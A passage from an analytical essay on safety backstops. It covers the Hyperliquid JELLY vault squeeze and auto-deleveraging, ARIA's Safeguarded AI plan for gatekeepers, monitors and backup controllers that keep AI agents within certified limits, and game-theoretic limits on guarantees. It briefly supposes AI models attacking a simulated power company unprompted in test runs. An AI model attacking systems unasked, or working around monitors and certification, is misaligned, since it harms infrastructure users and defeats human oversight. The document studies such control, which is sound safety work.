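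The vault was now short about 398 million JELLY tokens, at an average price of 1.13 cents. Large purchases on other markets then pushed the price up by 250% according to OAK Research, or 400% according to the wiki. Arkham adds that other traders also went long, expecting the squeeze to continue.

Reports disagree about the size of the short and of the vault's loss. Two of the three figures for the short are compatible because they value it at different times, $4.1 million when the trader opened it and $4.5 million (OAK Research) when the vault took it over. Blockworks' *A perp too far* gives $8 million, which may include the two long positions. The vault's largest paper loss was $13.5 million according to CoinDesk's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025), about $12 million according to OAK Research, and $10 million according to Lim's *Hyperliquid to Compensate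 JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols*. For a short of 398 million tokens, a loss of $13.5 million implies a price of about 4.5 cents. That fits the wiki's peak of 5 cents but not the 50 cents in CoinDesk's article, which would have meant a loss of nearly $200 million.

An earlier case that March shows how much the vault's losses depended on the size of the market. The vault took over a long position in ether, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, from a trader who had built it up to $307 million. Some observers suspected that he too had withdrawn money to force the liquidation. The Block's *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss* reports a loss of about $4 million, or 1.3% of the position. On JELLY, the paper loss reached three times the value of the position, because a few million dollars could multiply the price of such a small token.

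Hyperliquid says the vault's takeovers are profitable on average. Like any probabilistic guarantee, that average is a fair guide when positions fail by chance, but not when a trader can choose to hand the vault a position and then make its losses worse. The margin that came with the JELLY position offered little protection, because JELLY's price more than tripled and the vault takes over with a margin of at most 11% of a position's value, even where Hyperliquid's minimum margin is highest.

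Auto-deleveraging should have limited the loss, but it never started. According to OAK Research, the exchange compared the loss with the assets of the whole HLP pool, about $290 million by the wiki's count, rather than with the liquidator vault's own money. The $13.5 million loss was under 5% of the pool, so the size of the backstop delayed the next layer of protection and left more money exposed. Earlier auto-deleveraging would probably have closed the trader's own long positions, because they were among the most profitable on the other side.

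### A settlement price chosen by vote

The vault held the short for over two hours. Hyperliquid's validators, who run the computers that confirm its transactions, then voted to remove JELLY futures from the exchange. According to the wiki, the vote was unanimous and took two minutes. The exchange closed every position at 0.95 cents, close to the trader's opening price, instead of the current market price.

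Arkham calculates that this turned the vault's loss into a gain of about $700,000. The next day, in a statement Lim quotes, Hyperliquid promised to refund traders with long positions, except flagged accounts, as if they had closed at 3.7555 cents. At that price the vault would have lost about $10.5 million. The exchange's foundation paid for the refunds, so the exchange still bore some of the cost.

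According to Arkham, the three accounts had deposited $7.17 million, withdrawn $6.26 million and still held about $900,000. CoinDesk also reports a small loss for the trader. Neither source shows whether the operation as a whole lost money, because the people behind it may have held JELLY or related contracts elsewhere.

None of the remaining automatic steps was about to stop the loss. The price might have collapsed without any vote, since buyers who push up the price of a small token often cannot sell at that price. But it might also have kept rising. CoinDesk reports that JELLY jumped 560% when Binance, the largest crypto exchange, announced its own JELLY futures.

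OAK Research thinks the attack could have destroyed Hyperliquid. A paper loss of 5% of the pool doesn't show that by itself, although a short position's losses have no upper limit. At the vault's entry price, JELLY would have had to reach about 74 cents to use up $290 million.

The vote protected the pool's depositors, but the published rules had told traders that positions would close at market-based prices. Blockworks calls the rescue a "validator put", after the put option. Depositors who expect another rescue have less reason to worry about the risks the pool takes. Traders now have to guess when validators will intervene and which price they will choose. In this case, their choice favoured the exchange's own pool.

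Hyperliquid then capped the vault at a small share of the pool and made auto-deleveraging depend on the vault's own losses. It also tied the limit on total positions in a token to the token's market value. In May it added lower leverage limits for larger positions, according to the wiki.

A cap of, say, 1% of $290 million would have limited the vault's capital to $2.9 million, which would have run out when JELLY reached about 1.9 cents. Auto-deleveraging would then have closed long positions, including the trader's. A trader could still try to win the $2.9 million, but that is much less than $13.5 million.

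Validators also gained a formal way to vote on removing tokens. CryptoRank quotes the exchange's plan to hold the first vote on 29 March as a demonstration, on futures in the token MYRO. The procedure makes emergency decisions more predictable, but they are still not automatic.

### The crash of October 2025

On Friday, 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on China and export controls on software. Bitcoin, which had reached a record high a few days earlier, fell by more than 12%, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025). Bloomberg's *Crypto's Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025) reports that a record $19 billion in bets were wiped out. It attributes this to leverage, automatic sales and low liquidity at an hour when few people were trading. Forced sales lowered the price for everyone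 who still had to sell, as the pension funds' sales had in 1987.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven such crashes and dates the start of the October 2025 crash to 20:50 UTC. Before five of the crashes, price movements showed a statistical pattern that can signal growing instability. The pattern was absent before the October crash, so the study classes that crash as externally triggered. This classification does not establish the cause, because the pattern did appear before the April 2025 crash, which also followed a tariff announcement.

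DL News reports that many exchanges used auto-deleveraging to close profitable short positions. Hyperliquid publishes every transaction, so researchers can reconstruct what its auto-deleveraging did. Between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC, it closed about $2.1 billion of positions. Chitra counts 34,983 closures, affecting 19,337 accounts and 162 contracts. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) finds $2.05 billion in a sample of 75 tokens, and shows that prices fell across the market rather than in one token. Limiting positions in small tokens would have helped against the JELLY trader, but it does little against a market-wide fall.

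Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent, but besides cutting winning traders' profits, it can remove their protection when they most need it. Suppose someone owns $1 million of a token and holds a short position of the same size, so that a fall in the price costs him nothing. If the exchange closes the short halfway through the crash, he keeps its profit so far, but if his tokens then lose another $100,000 in value, he bears the whole loss. To protect himself he may sell the tokens, which lowers the price further.

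Chitra, who works at the crypto firm Gauntlet, estimates that failed accounts on Hyperliquid had a combined deficit of about $100 million. By his calculation, the exchange took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more of winning traders' profits than it needed to cover the deficit. The first version of his paper gave much larger losses because it counted those traders' deposits as well as their profits. He corrected the method after public criticism. *Slippage-at-Risk* repeats one of the figures from the first version, $704.6 million. Chitra suspects that Binance's excess was larger than Hyperliquid's, but Binance does not publish the account data needed to check this.

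By the end of November, the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half, while the total on Binance had recovered to its earlier level. Some traders blamed aggressive auto-deleveraging. Chitra reports their view without testing it against other explanations, such as competition from newer exchanges.

### Solvent, fair and profitable

Chitra proves that no auto-deleveraging rule can fully satisfy three aims at once: keeping the exchange solvent, treating traders fairly and protecting the exchange's future revenue. Solvency and revenue conflict because the traders with the largest profits are often the best customers. Taking their profits first restores solvency quickly but leaves them less money for later trades, on which the exchange earns fees. If the exchange spares them, it has to take more from other traders or carry the loss itself.

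The problem persists as an exchange grows, because the total shortfall $D$ tends to grow in proportion to the number of positions, while the largest single profit usually grows more slowly. A big enough shortfall can take the entire profit of even the most successful trader if he is first in the queue. This is less of a threat under a proportional rule, which takes the fraction $D/U$ of every winner's profit, where $U$ is the winners' total profit. $D$ and $U$ can grow together without raising that fraction.

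Chitra argues that the proportional rule is the only one that meets three conditions of fairness. A trader who had more profit before must not end up with less than one who had less. Multiplying every amount by the same number must not change anyone's share of the loss. Traders must not be able to reduce their losses by splitting a position between several accounts. If two traders have made $100 and $99 and the exchange needs $100, a queue can take everything from the first and nothing from the second. The proportional rule leaves both with a little under $50.

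Queues also give traders something to manipulate. BitMEX shows its users where they stand in the queue. Hyperliquid ranks them by

$$\frac{\text{current price}}{\text{entry price}}\times\frac{\text{position value}}{\text{account value}} .$$

A trader who bought at $100 has a score of 4.8 when the price is $120, her position is worth $12,000 and her account is worth $3,000. If she sells and immediately buys back, her entry price becomes $120 and her score drops to 4.0, although her risk is the same. If she halves the position instead, her score drops to 2.4 and the exchange is safer. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) proposes rules that ignore entry prices, so selling and buying back would not help her.

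The choice of rule matters more when an exchange uses it repeatedly. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) divides the October episode into 16 rounds. A fixed queue can take from the same accounts round after round, even when others have far more profit. The exchange also has to decide how much to take before it knows the prices at which the failed positions will close, so it can easily take too much or too little.

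Chitra and colleagues replayed the 16 rounds under several rules and scored each rule on how far it missed the amount needed and how unevenly it spread the burden, with lower scores being better. Hyperliquid's queue scored $64.9 million, an algorithm that adjusts after each round scored $4.4 million, and a proportional rule rounded to whole contracts scored $3.4 million. Exchanges could have used either of the last two with the information they had at the time.

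The replay holds prices and every trader's behaviour fixed, so it leaves out market makers who withdraw, traders who place orders strategically and any effect of the rule on later liquidations. The results are good evidence about how to divide a given loss, but weak evidence about how large the loss would be once traders knew the new rule.

Traders with profitable positions could respond to the risk of auto-deleveraging by closing them early, because Hyperliquid promises that users with no open positions never share in losses. In a falling market, this means buying back short positions, which supports the price. It also leaves less unrealised profit for the exchange to take, so the remaining winners have to give up a larger share of theirs. Under a proportional rule, every winner has the incentive to close early, whereas in a queue it is strongest for those near the front.

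Even a rule that nobody could manipulate would involve a choice between fairness and safety. Prices may fall again minutes after the first round of closures, as they did in October, and the exchange is then safer if it has already closed the most highly leveraged winning positions. Chitra shows how to weight closures by risk, but they are then no longer proportional to profit. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* offers a range of rules between proportional sharing and a method that reduces the highest exposures first, and suggests that each exchange use its own past data to choose among them. However, those data show how traders responded to the old rule, and they may respond differently to a new one.

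## The Safeguarded AI proposal for AI systems in open environments

Each backup controller described so far was designed for one kind of machine or market. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), looked for a method that would work for powerful AI systems in many settings. At launch, ARIA (2024) planned to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits on a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

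Supply on a power grid has to match demand from second to second, because parts of the network shut down if generation falls too far short. An AI dispatcher would decide which power plants run and how much spare capacity to keep ready. The lines and turbines follow physical laws, but power companies, households and saboteurs can respond to what the dispatcher does.

### The model, the specification and the certificate

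Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, argues that testing cannot give strong assurance about an AI system. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and a clean result reveals little about the others. He wants a proof that covers an infinite family $I$ of plausible conditions:

$$\text{for every } C\in I:\quad \Pr(\text{unsafe outcome}\mid \text{AI system},\,C)\le p .$$

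Here $C$ is one set of conditions in which the system might start work, and $p$ is the agreed limit on risk.

The proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how they change. For a power grid, it would include the plants, lines, weather and demand. AI models would draft parts of it from scientific papers and data, and people would audit every change. The world model has to represent both risks with known probabilities, such as the failure of a well-studied type of turbine, and possibilities to which nobody can assign a probability.

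A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. If nobody dispatched power on a grid, the grid would soon fail, so most blackouts under the AI would have happened anyway and would not count against it. A useful specification would instead compare the AI with the present dispatchers.

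A proof certificate is a proof detailed enough for a small, simple program to check. An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, because a wrong proof will fail the check. ARIA describes the certificate as verifying that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. The certificate therefore offers no assurance about the controller if the world behaves differently from the model.

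In the thesis's main design, the gatekeeper certifies a trained controller before deployment. A variant also checks each action while the controller runs.

### When observations depart from the model

Dalrymple also wants software to compare incoming data with the world model, especially with the claims the safety proof relies on. The software should detect early when the real environment differs from the model in a way that could affect safety.

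One candidate design he describes, the black-box Simplex architecture, includes a backup controller. The architecture works like the filters that keep a system inside its recoverable set, except that the verifier only has to show that a recovery would very likely succeed. The backup controller also takes over if the verifier runs out of time.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the backup a wider role. If monitoring suggests that the world model is inaccurate, operators could disable the AI. Since shutting down a self-driving car on the road would be dangerous, the paper proposes a trustworthy backup system that can take over and reach a safe state.

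An inaccurate model can also invalidate the proof of recovery. Suppose the grid model allows for the loss of a 1.5 GW plant and a forecasting error of 1 GW, so the dispatcher keeps 2.5 GW in reserve. If demand unexpectedly jumps by 3 GW, the monitor detects the jump, but a backup controller that relies on the same reserve is 0.5 GW short.

Dalrymple and colleagues address this problem in their self-driving example by giving the backup system a more limited specification and a separate world model with weaker assumptions. A power grid's backup might disconnect a few districts. This would work for a much wider range of surprises because it cuts demand instead of predicting it, but those districts would lose power. An attacker who wanted to black them out could try to trigger the backup.

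### Bidders, consumers and attackers

Dalrymple's thesis lists open games and mean-field games among the modelling languages that the programme hoped to unify. An open game describes players whose choices affect one another, and it can be joined to other games to form a larger one. A mean-field game describes a crowd so large that each member responds only to the crowd's average behaviour. Open games could represent power companies, and mean-field games could represent households.

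Suppose the dispatcher must hold 2.5 GW in reserve and companies can offer 3 GW, including 1 GW from a single company. The others can supply only 2 GW, so the dispatcher has to buy the remaining 0.5 GW from that company. If the company knows this, it can demand a very high price. The grid stays safe and the certificate holds, but customers pay more. A price limit would protect them, but the company might then decline to sell, leaving the dispatcher without enough reserve.

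Consumers can make the model wrong without noticing. A grid might have 500,000 car chargers that each draw 7 kW when switched on. On a typical night 10% are on at any moment, drawing 350 MW in total. If their owners act independently, the total typically varies by only about 1.5 MW, and a model fitted to past data would give a jump of 3,000 MW a probability of practically zero. The AI dispatcher then starts cutting prices when the wind is strong, and owners install an app that charges their cars whenever the price drops. The next price cut switches on all the chargers at once, and demand rises by 3,150 MW. The old data were accurate, but the dispatcher's own prices made the owners act together, much as falling prices made portfolio insurers sell together in 1987.

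An attacker who takes over the app's server can do the same thing at the worst moment, such as just after the largest plant has failed. He might also send false meter readings that match the model, so the monitor detects nothing. The model can account for him only by assuming which devices and measurements he can control.

### A guarantee over a set of possible models

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours without estimating how likely each one is. The verifier then has to prove that the system is safe for every combination. If $B$ contains all these combinations, the condition is

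$$\max_{b\in B}\ \Pr(\text{unsafe outcome}\mid \text{AI system},\,b)\le p .$$

As in the pursuit games, the guarantee does not depend on anyone's motives. It covers both a household that wants cheap power and a saboteur who wants a blackout, provided that $B$ contains what they do. The model can still be precise about machinery whose behavior engineers know.

The cost depends on the size of $B$. A reserve of 2.5 GW is enough if owners always charge their cars independently, but the grid needs about 5.65 GW if all the chargers may switch on together. At an assumed price of £10 per megawatt per hour, the extra reserve would cost about £276 million a year. Dalrymple looked for applications that could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so protecting against this one possibility could use up most of the gain.

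Capable attackers can make $B$ too large for any guarantee. If an attacker could shut down every plant connected to the internet, no affordable reserve is sufficient and the verifier cannot certify any dispatcher. The operator then has to make a narrower assumption, such as that an attacker can disable at most two plants at once. This assumption is a disturbance bound, and whether it holds depends on the plants' computer security.

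Engineers can sometimes make a smaller set realistic by changing the equipment. If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts, the 3,150 MW arrives at about 315 MW per minute, which gives slower plants time to respond. An attacker who can rewrite the charger's software can remove the delay, so the grid's certificate also needs evidence that attackers can't do this.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a safety property proved for $n$ steps should hold in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A dispatcher that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year, so if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the bound for a full year is about 90%. The formula suits random errors with a known frequency. An attacker searches for situations that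 the model gets wrong, so past data may greatly understate $\varepsilon$.

Checking a large set is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A level 8 verifier measures how much it has left unchecked. A level 7 verifier starts where failures seem most likely and would eventually cover every case, but it doesn't measure its progress. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme to levels 7 to 9, accepting estimates that become exact only in the limit, provided they incorporate adversarial training. KataGo's defenders also trained it against simulated attackers, but new attackers still beat it. A level 7 check that stops early could similarly miss an attack.

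### Can a model cover the world?

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Dickson objects that a proof is about a mathematical model, while the danger is in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public could challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

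Their other reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans must also be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing for a system under attack, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover all of them. For example, an attacker may need to understand only one brand of charger to black out a city, but the model's builders have to bound the behaviour of every device that could cause the blackout.

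Dalrymple and colleagues use adaptation as an argument against relying on tests. They note that a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles may stop being a useful guide if human drivers become more aggressive around it. A world model fitted to those miles would have the same weakness unless its set of behaviours included the more aggressive driving.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". In their field, which deals with systems that must almost never fail, engineers assure a critical component mainly by understanding its design and operation almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI at present. They would instead assume that the AI will sometimes fail, and surround it with several layers of simpler guards and backups.

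Dalrymple and colleagues disagree with Bloomfield and Rushby less than it first appears. A gatekeeper that can verify an AI system's outputs doesn't need information about how the system works internally. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring, backup systems and several layers of protection. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards need some model of their surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards would depend on AI to perceive those surroundings.

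Their warning about system boundaries is harder to answer. They point out that complex systems often fail even when every component works as specified, because the designers considered only the mechanism and its immediate surroundings. The banking collapse of 2008 is one of their examples. A grid model that ends at the electricity meter would leave out the charging app, its owner and anyone who might attack its server. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety, but an auditor has no general way to confirm that nothing is missing.

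### The revised thesis

The programme has since changed course. Ammann, its new director, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis she published in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for modelling and verification. Timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

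Dalrymple's original thesis shows why agreement mattered. It models two developers who each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. In one illustrative case, the safe route takes ten years and earns about 17% of mainstream AI's economic value during that time, but it lowers the chance of a disastrous accident from 50% to 0.6%. The model gives each developer these payoffs, where 1 is the value of winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident:

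| Developer's choice | Other developer chooses safe | Other developer chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If a developer believes that the other will choose the safe design with probability $q$, the safe design pays when

$$0.66q+0.08(1-q)>0.51q+0.28(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must exceed about 57%. Below that, mainstream AI pays better, even if the gatekeeper works perfectly. A loss of confidence in international agreement could therefore defeat the original plan without any technical failure.

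ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for the change. The original applications were meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded rapid progress had proved wrong. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects will run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

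Grid balancing is still a possible later application. For some automated systems of this kind, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that the verifier would certify as a single system. Neither she nor ARIA attributes the change to a failure to model people or markets. The change is therefore not evidence for or against the objections to world models.

Cybersecurity suits proof better than the electricity market does, even though attackers adapt constantly. A program receives its input as a string of bits, so a proof can cover every string an attacker could send, however cleverly chosen. Ammann cites seL4, a verified microkernel (the core of an operating system) that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

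Attackers can still exploit weaknesses that the proof doesn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into some verified systems by using physical properties of the hardware. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will need to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions behind them.

### How quickly a bound on attackers ages

A proof that covers every input remains valid as attackers improve, but an assumed limit on how many plants they can take over, or how difficult a break-in they can manage, can become false even if the grid has not changed.

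Recent progress in AI suggests how quickly this could happen. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that leading models can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length has recently doubled about every four months.

Suppose a grid's certificate assumes that no attacker can use AI to carry out a break-in that would take a skilled person more than 40 hours, and suppose today's models can manage one that would take four hours. If ability doubles every four months, this tenfold margin lasts about 13 months. If it doubled every seven months, roughly the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, the margin would last 23 months. An operator who relied on the older trend would overestimate the certificate's life by ten months. This is only a rough guide, because METR's tasks are not attacks on defended power plants.

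Tests of cyber ability can also be hard to turn into a bound. Suppose a new model attacks a simulated power company in 30% of test runs and its predecessor in 5%, although nobody asked either to attack. These rates would depend on the models' willingness to attack as well as their ability, so they would be weak evidence of how much either model would help a human attacker who gave it explicit instructions.

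Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying an AI system for a limited time. The system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again before the certificate expires. If attackers' ability doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 8 in a year but only about 1.7 in three months, so a grid that renewed its certificate every quarter could use a much smaller margin than one that renewed yearly. The operator would still rely on measurements of tested models, so an attacker with a more capable, untested model could exceed the bound on the certificate's first day.

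## Mathematical conditions for a guarantee when others respond

An assumed bound on other agents' behavior can become false because they grow more capable, as attackers on a power grid might, or because the controller itself changes how people behave. If no workable bound covers everything they might do, designers need a different assumption. They can assume that people will respond only weakly, forget, keep certain promises, or behave much as they did in recorded data.

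### A limited response

An operator of self-driving cars resets its cars' safety margin every month. If other drivers ignored the margin, 10 m would be enough. But they use the extra room to cut in, so every metre of margin creates a need for another $k$ metres. If $m_t$ is the margin in month $t$, the operator sets the next one to what this month's traffic required:

$$m_{t+1}=10+k\,m_t .$$

With a first margin of 10 m and $k=0.5$, the margin rises to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 m and settles at 20 m. For any $k$ between 0 and 1, it settles at $10/(1-k)$, which is 100 m when $k=0.9$. With $k=1.2$, it rises to 22, 36.4 and 53.7 m, passes 300 m at the tenth reset and keeps growing.

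A margin that is still rising towards 20 m is too small. In the first month the cars keep 10 m but need 15 m. If the operator starts at 40 m instead, its cars need only 30 m in the first month and 25 m in the second, so they have enough room throughout. Convergence alone does not keep the cars safe in the meantime, and it is better to start too high than too low.

The small-gain theorem, a standard result in control theory, covers any two systems that affect each other. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify its input. If the product of the two gains is below 1, a bounded disturbance produces only bounded effects, however long each system takes to react to the other. In the example, drivers might take half a metre for every metre of margin, and the cars might add 2.4 m of margin for every metre that drivers take, so the product is 1.2, which is above 1. The operator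 may be unable to change how drivers respond, but if better brakes let its cars add only 1.5 m, the product falls to 0.75 and the margin settles at 40 m. The portfolio insurers of 1987 were in a similar feedback loop.

Repeated updates can still settle when the product is above 1, if each response opposes the change that caused it and the updates are small enough. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts heavy traffic, so that the number of cars is 2,200 minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 1,000 would be correct. If the app starts at 900 and always repeats the last count, its forecasts go to 1,120, then 856, and keep swinging further from 1,000. If it moves only halfway to each new count, they go to 1,010, then 999, and settle. Smaller steps would not help with the safety margin when $k=1.2$, because there each change causes another in the same direction.

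Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, prove a related theorem for predictive models. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the model's loss on a data point $z$. Repeated retraining fits each model to the data that the previous one produced:

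$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move, on average, when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large $\gamma$ means a sharply defined minimum. A change of one unit in $\theta$ moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope by at most $\beta\varepsilon$, which moves the best new parameters by at most $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model if

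$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

With a squared loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, and the safety margin example becomes a special case in which $\varepsilon=k$.

Convergence depends on the shape of the loss as well as the strength of the response. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is linear and retraining jumps between the two most extreme settings forever, however weakly the data respond. A neural network's loss is rarely strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without that condition, but changes the assumption about how the data respond. Rescaling the parameters does not help, because it leaves $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ unchanged, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out. It does help if some of the data do not respond at all. *Partially Performative Prediction*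 (2026) shows that the critical factor is then multiplied by the fraction that does respond, so if a quarter of the drivers ignored the margin, 1.2 would become 0.9.

Retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says that in practice people therefore stop once the updates become small. When the response is strong, the model can still be far from stable at that point. With $k=0.9$, an operator that stops when a reset adds only 0.1 m is still 0.9 m short of the stable value.

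The sensitivity is also hard to measure. The theorem requires a limit on it that holds between any two settings, but a trial of slightly different margins in a few cities measures only the response near the current margin. If everybody reacts at the same threshold, no finite limit exists. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because no prediction is right once people have reacted to it. An opponent who acts exactly at a backup controller's trigger point responds just as abruptly.

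### Opponents who remember

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying a given model produces the same data every time. This assumption fails if drivers' reactions depend on how a car behaved last month. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies opponents whose behaviour can depend on the whole history of play.

In their setting, a learner chooses an action in each round and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The loss $f_t$ in round $t$ may depend on every action so far, $X_1,\dots,X_t$. Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which compares its total loss with

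$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y),$$

where $y$ is the best single action in hindsight. In this comparison the opponent still reacts to what the learner really did, even though the learner now supposedly plays $y$. Arora and colleagues replace it with policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y),$$

the loss from playing $y$ all along and facing the opponent's reaction to that.

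Suppose a robotaxi company drives assertively on its first day in a city, and residents respond by blocking its cars every day for the next 999 days. The company's ordinary regret is zero, because nothing it could have done on a blocked day would have helped. Its policy regret is 999 days, because residents would never have blocked a car if the company had driven gently from the start.

Arora and colleagues use an opponent of this kind to prove that any learner's policy regret can grow in proportion to time. The opponent picks an action that the learner has some nonzero probability $p$ of choosing first. If the learner does choose it, the opponent punishes the learner in every later round. Over $T$ rounds the expected policy regret is about $pT$. If the learner chooses between two first moves by tossing a coin, it loses about half of all rounds on average. More data cannot help, because the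 learner makes its first move before it has any data and cannot take it back.

A learner can lower its ordinary regret by provoking its opponent. If some action always brings the maximum loss in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it does badly, but its regret stays low because every alternative it is compared with also does badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. An operator who judged a cautious car by ordinary regret could find it nearly optimal even though people blocked it every day.

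Access to the learner's software also helps such an opponent, although it does not weaken a robust guarantee. EXP3, a popular algorithm, keeps a probability for each action and raises the probability of those that have done well. An opponent who runs a copy can set each action's loss equal to its current probability. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all actions equally often and keeps losing, even though playing any one action constantly would soon have brought only very small losses.

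Learning becomes possible again if the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues make the learner repeat each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and learn only from the block's average loss. The opponent may still be reacting to the previous action in the first $m$ rounds of a block, but after that its behaviour reflects only the present one. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret of the new one is at most

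$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

With a million rounds, a memory of five rounds, blocks of 100 and $R(J)=\sqrt J$, the bound is 60,100, or about 6% of the rounds. Over a billion rounds, with blocks of 1,000, it falls to 0.6%. The learner doesn't need to know $m$ exactly, but its blocks have to be longer than $m$. If drivers remember a car's behaviour for a month, an operator that tries each way of driving for a week will mostly observe reactions to the ways it tried earlier.

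An irreversible failure has the same effect as an opponent who never forgets. A crashed car or a bankrupt exchange cannot return to its earlier position by acting well in later rounds. The 6% bound is useful when a bad round means a short delay, but not when it means a death. A backup controller can keep a learner away from such failures, so that it makes only mistakes it can recover from, but the controller cannot stop other people from remembering that they saw it take over.

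### Promises from other agents

Designers can also make other agents responsible for part of the guarantee. In an assume–guarantee contract, a component is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions. In the two-car example, the follower is guaranteed not to hit the leader, provided the leader brakes no harder than 8 m/s². The leader's contract would have to guarantee that it never brakes harder than that. An engineer can then check each car separately and combine the results, without modelling how the drivers think. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety works similarly, though its limits are duties that other drivers may never have agreed to.

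Two controllers can each satisfy a guarantee that depends on the other's behavior and still cause an accident. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each is guaranteed to keep right if the other keeps right. If both drive down the middle, they collide, but neither has violated its guarantee, because neither condition was met. An engineer who verified each guarantee and then assumed both conditions to conclude that the cars would pass safely would be arguing in a circle.

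The circular dependence between the two cars' promises disappears if each promise covers one more time step than its condition. Each car promises to keep right in the first tenth of a second whatever happens, and in every later tenth of a second if the other car has kept right until then. Both therefore keep right in the first step, and whenever both have kept right so far, their promises require them to keep right in the next step. By induction, they always keep right. The argument works because the promises concern something that must never happen, which is a car leaving the right side. It fails for promises to act eventually. If each car promises to enter the narrow stretch after the other has passed, both can wait forever without breaking a promise.

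Even a sound set of contracts protects nobody from an agent who ignores them. Equipment can enforce some promises directly, as a speed limiter does. Others depend on penalties. If a firm gains $g$ by breaking a promise and inspectors catch it with probability $p$, a fine $F$ deters a firm that cares only about money when

$$pF>g .$$

A fine must exceed £200,000 to deter a firm that gains £10,000 from a violation and has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught. If the firm would go bankrupt after losing £50,000, raising the fine above that amount has no further effect, and inspectors would have to catch more than 20% of violations. Crypto exchanges have the same problem with traders, so they require margin in advance.

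Penalties also don't prevent honest mistakes, such as the Russian crew's over Überlingen. A contract therefore needs a way to detect a violation early and a backup controller that does not rely on the broken promise. In traffic, for example, a car may need to leave more distance behind any car that has just braked harder than it should.

### Conformal prediction when people react
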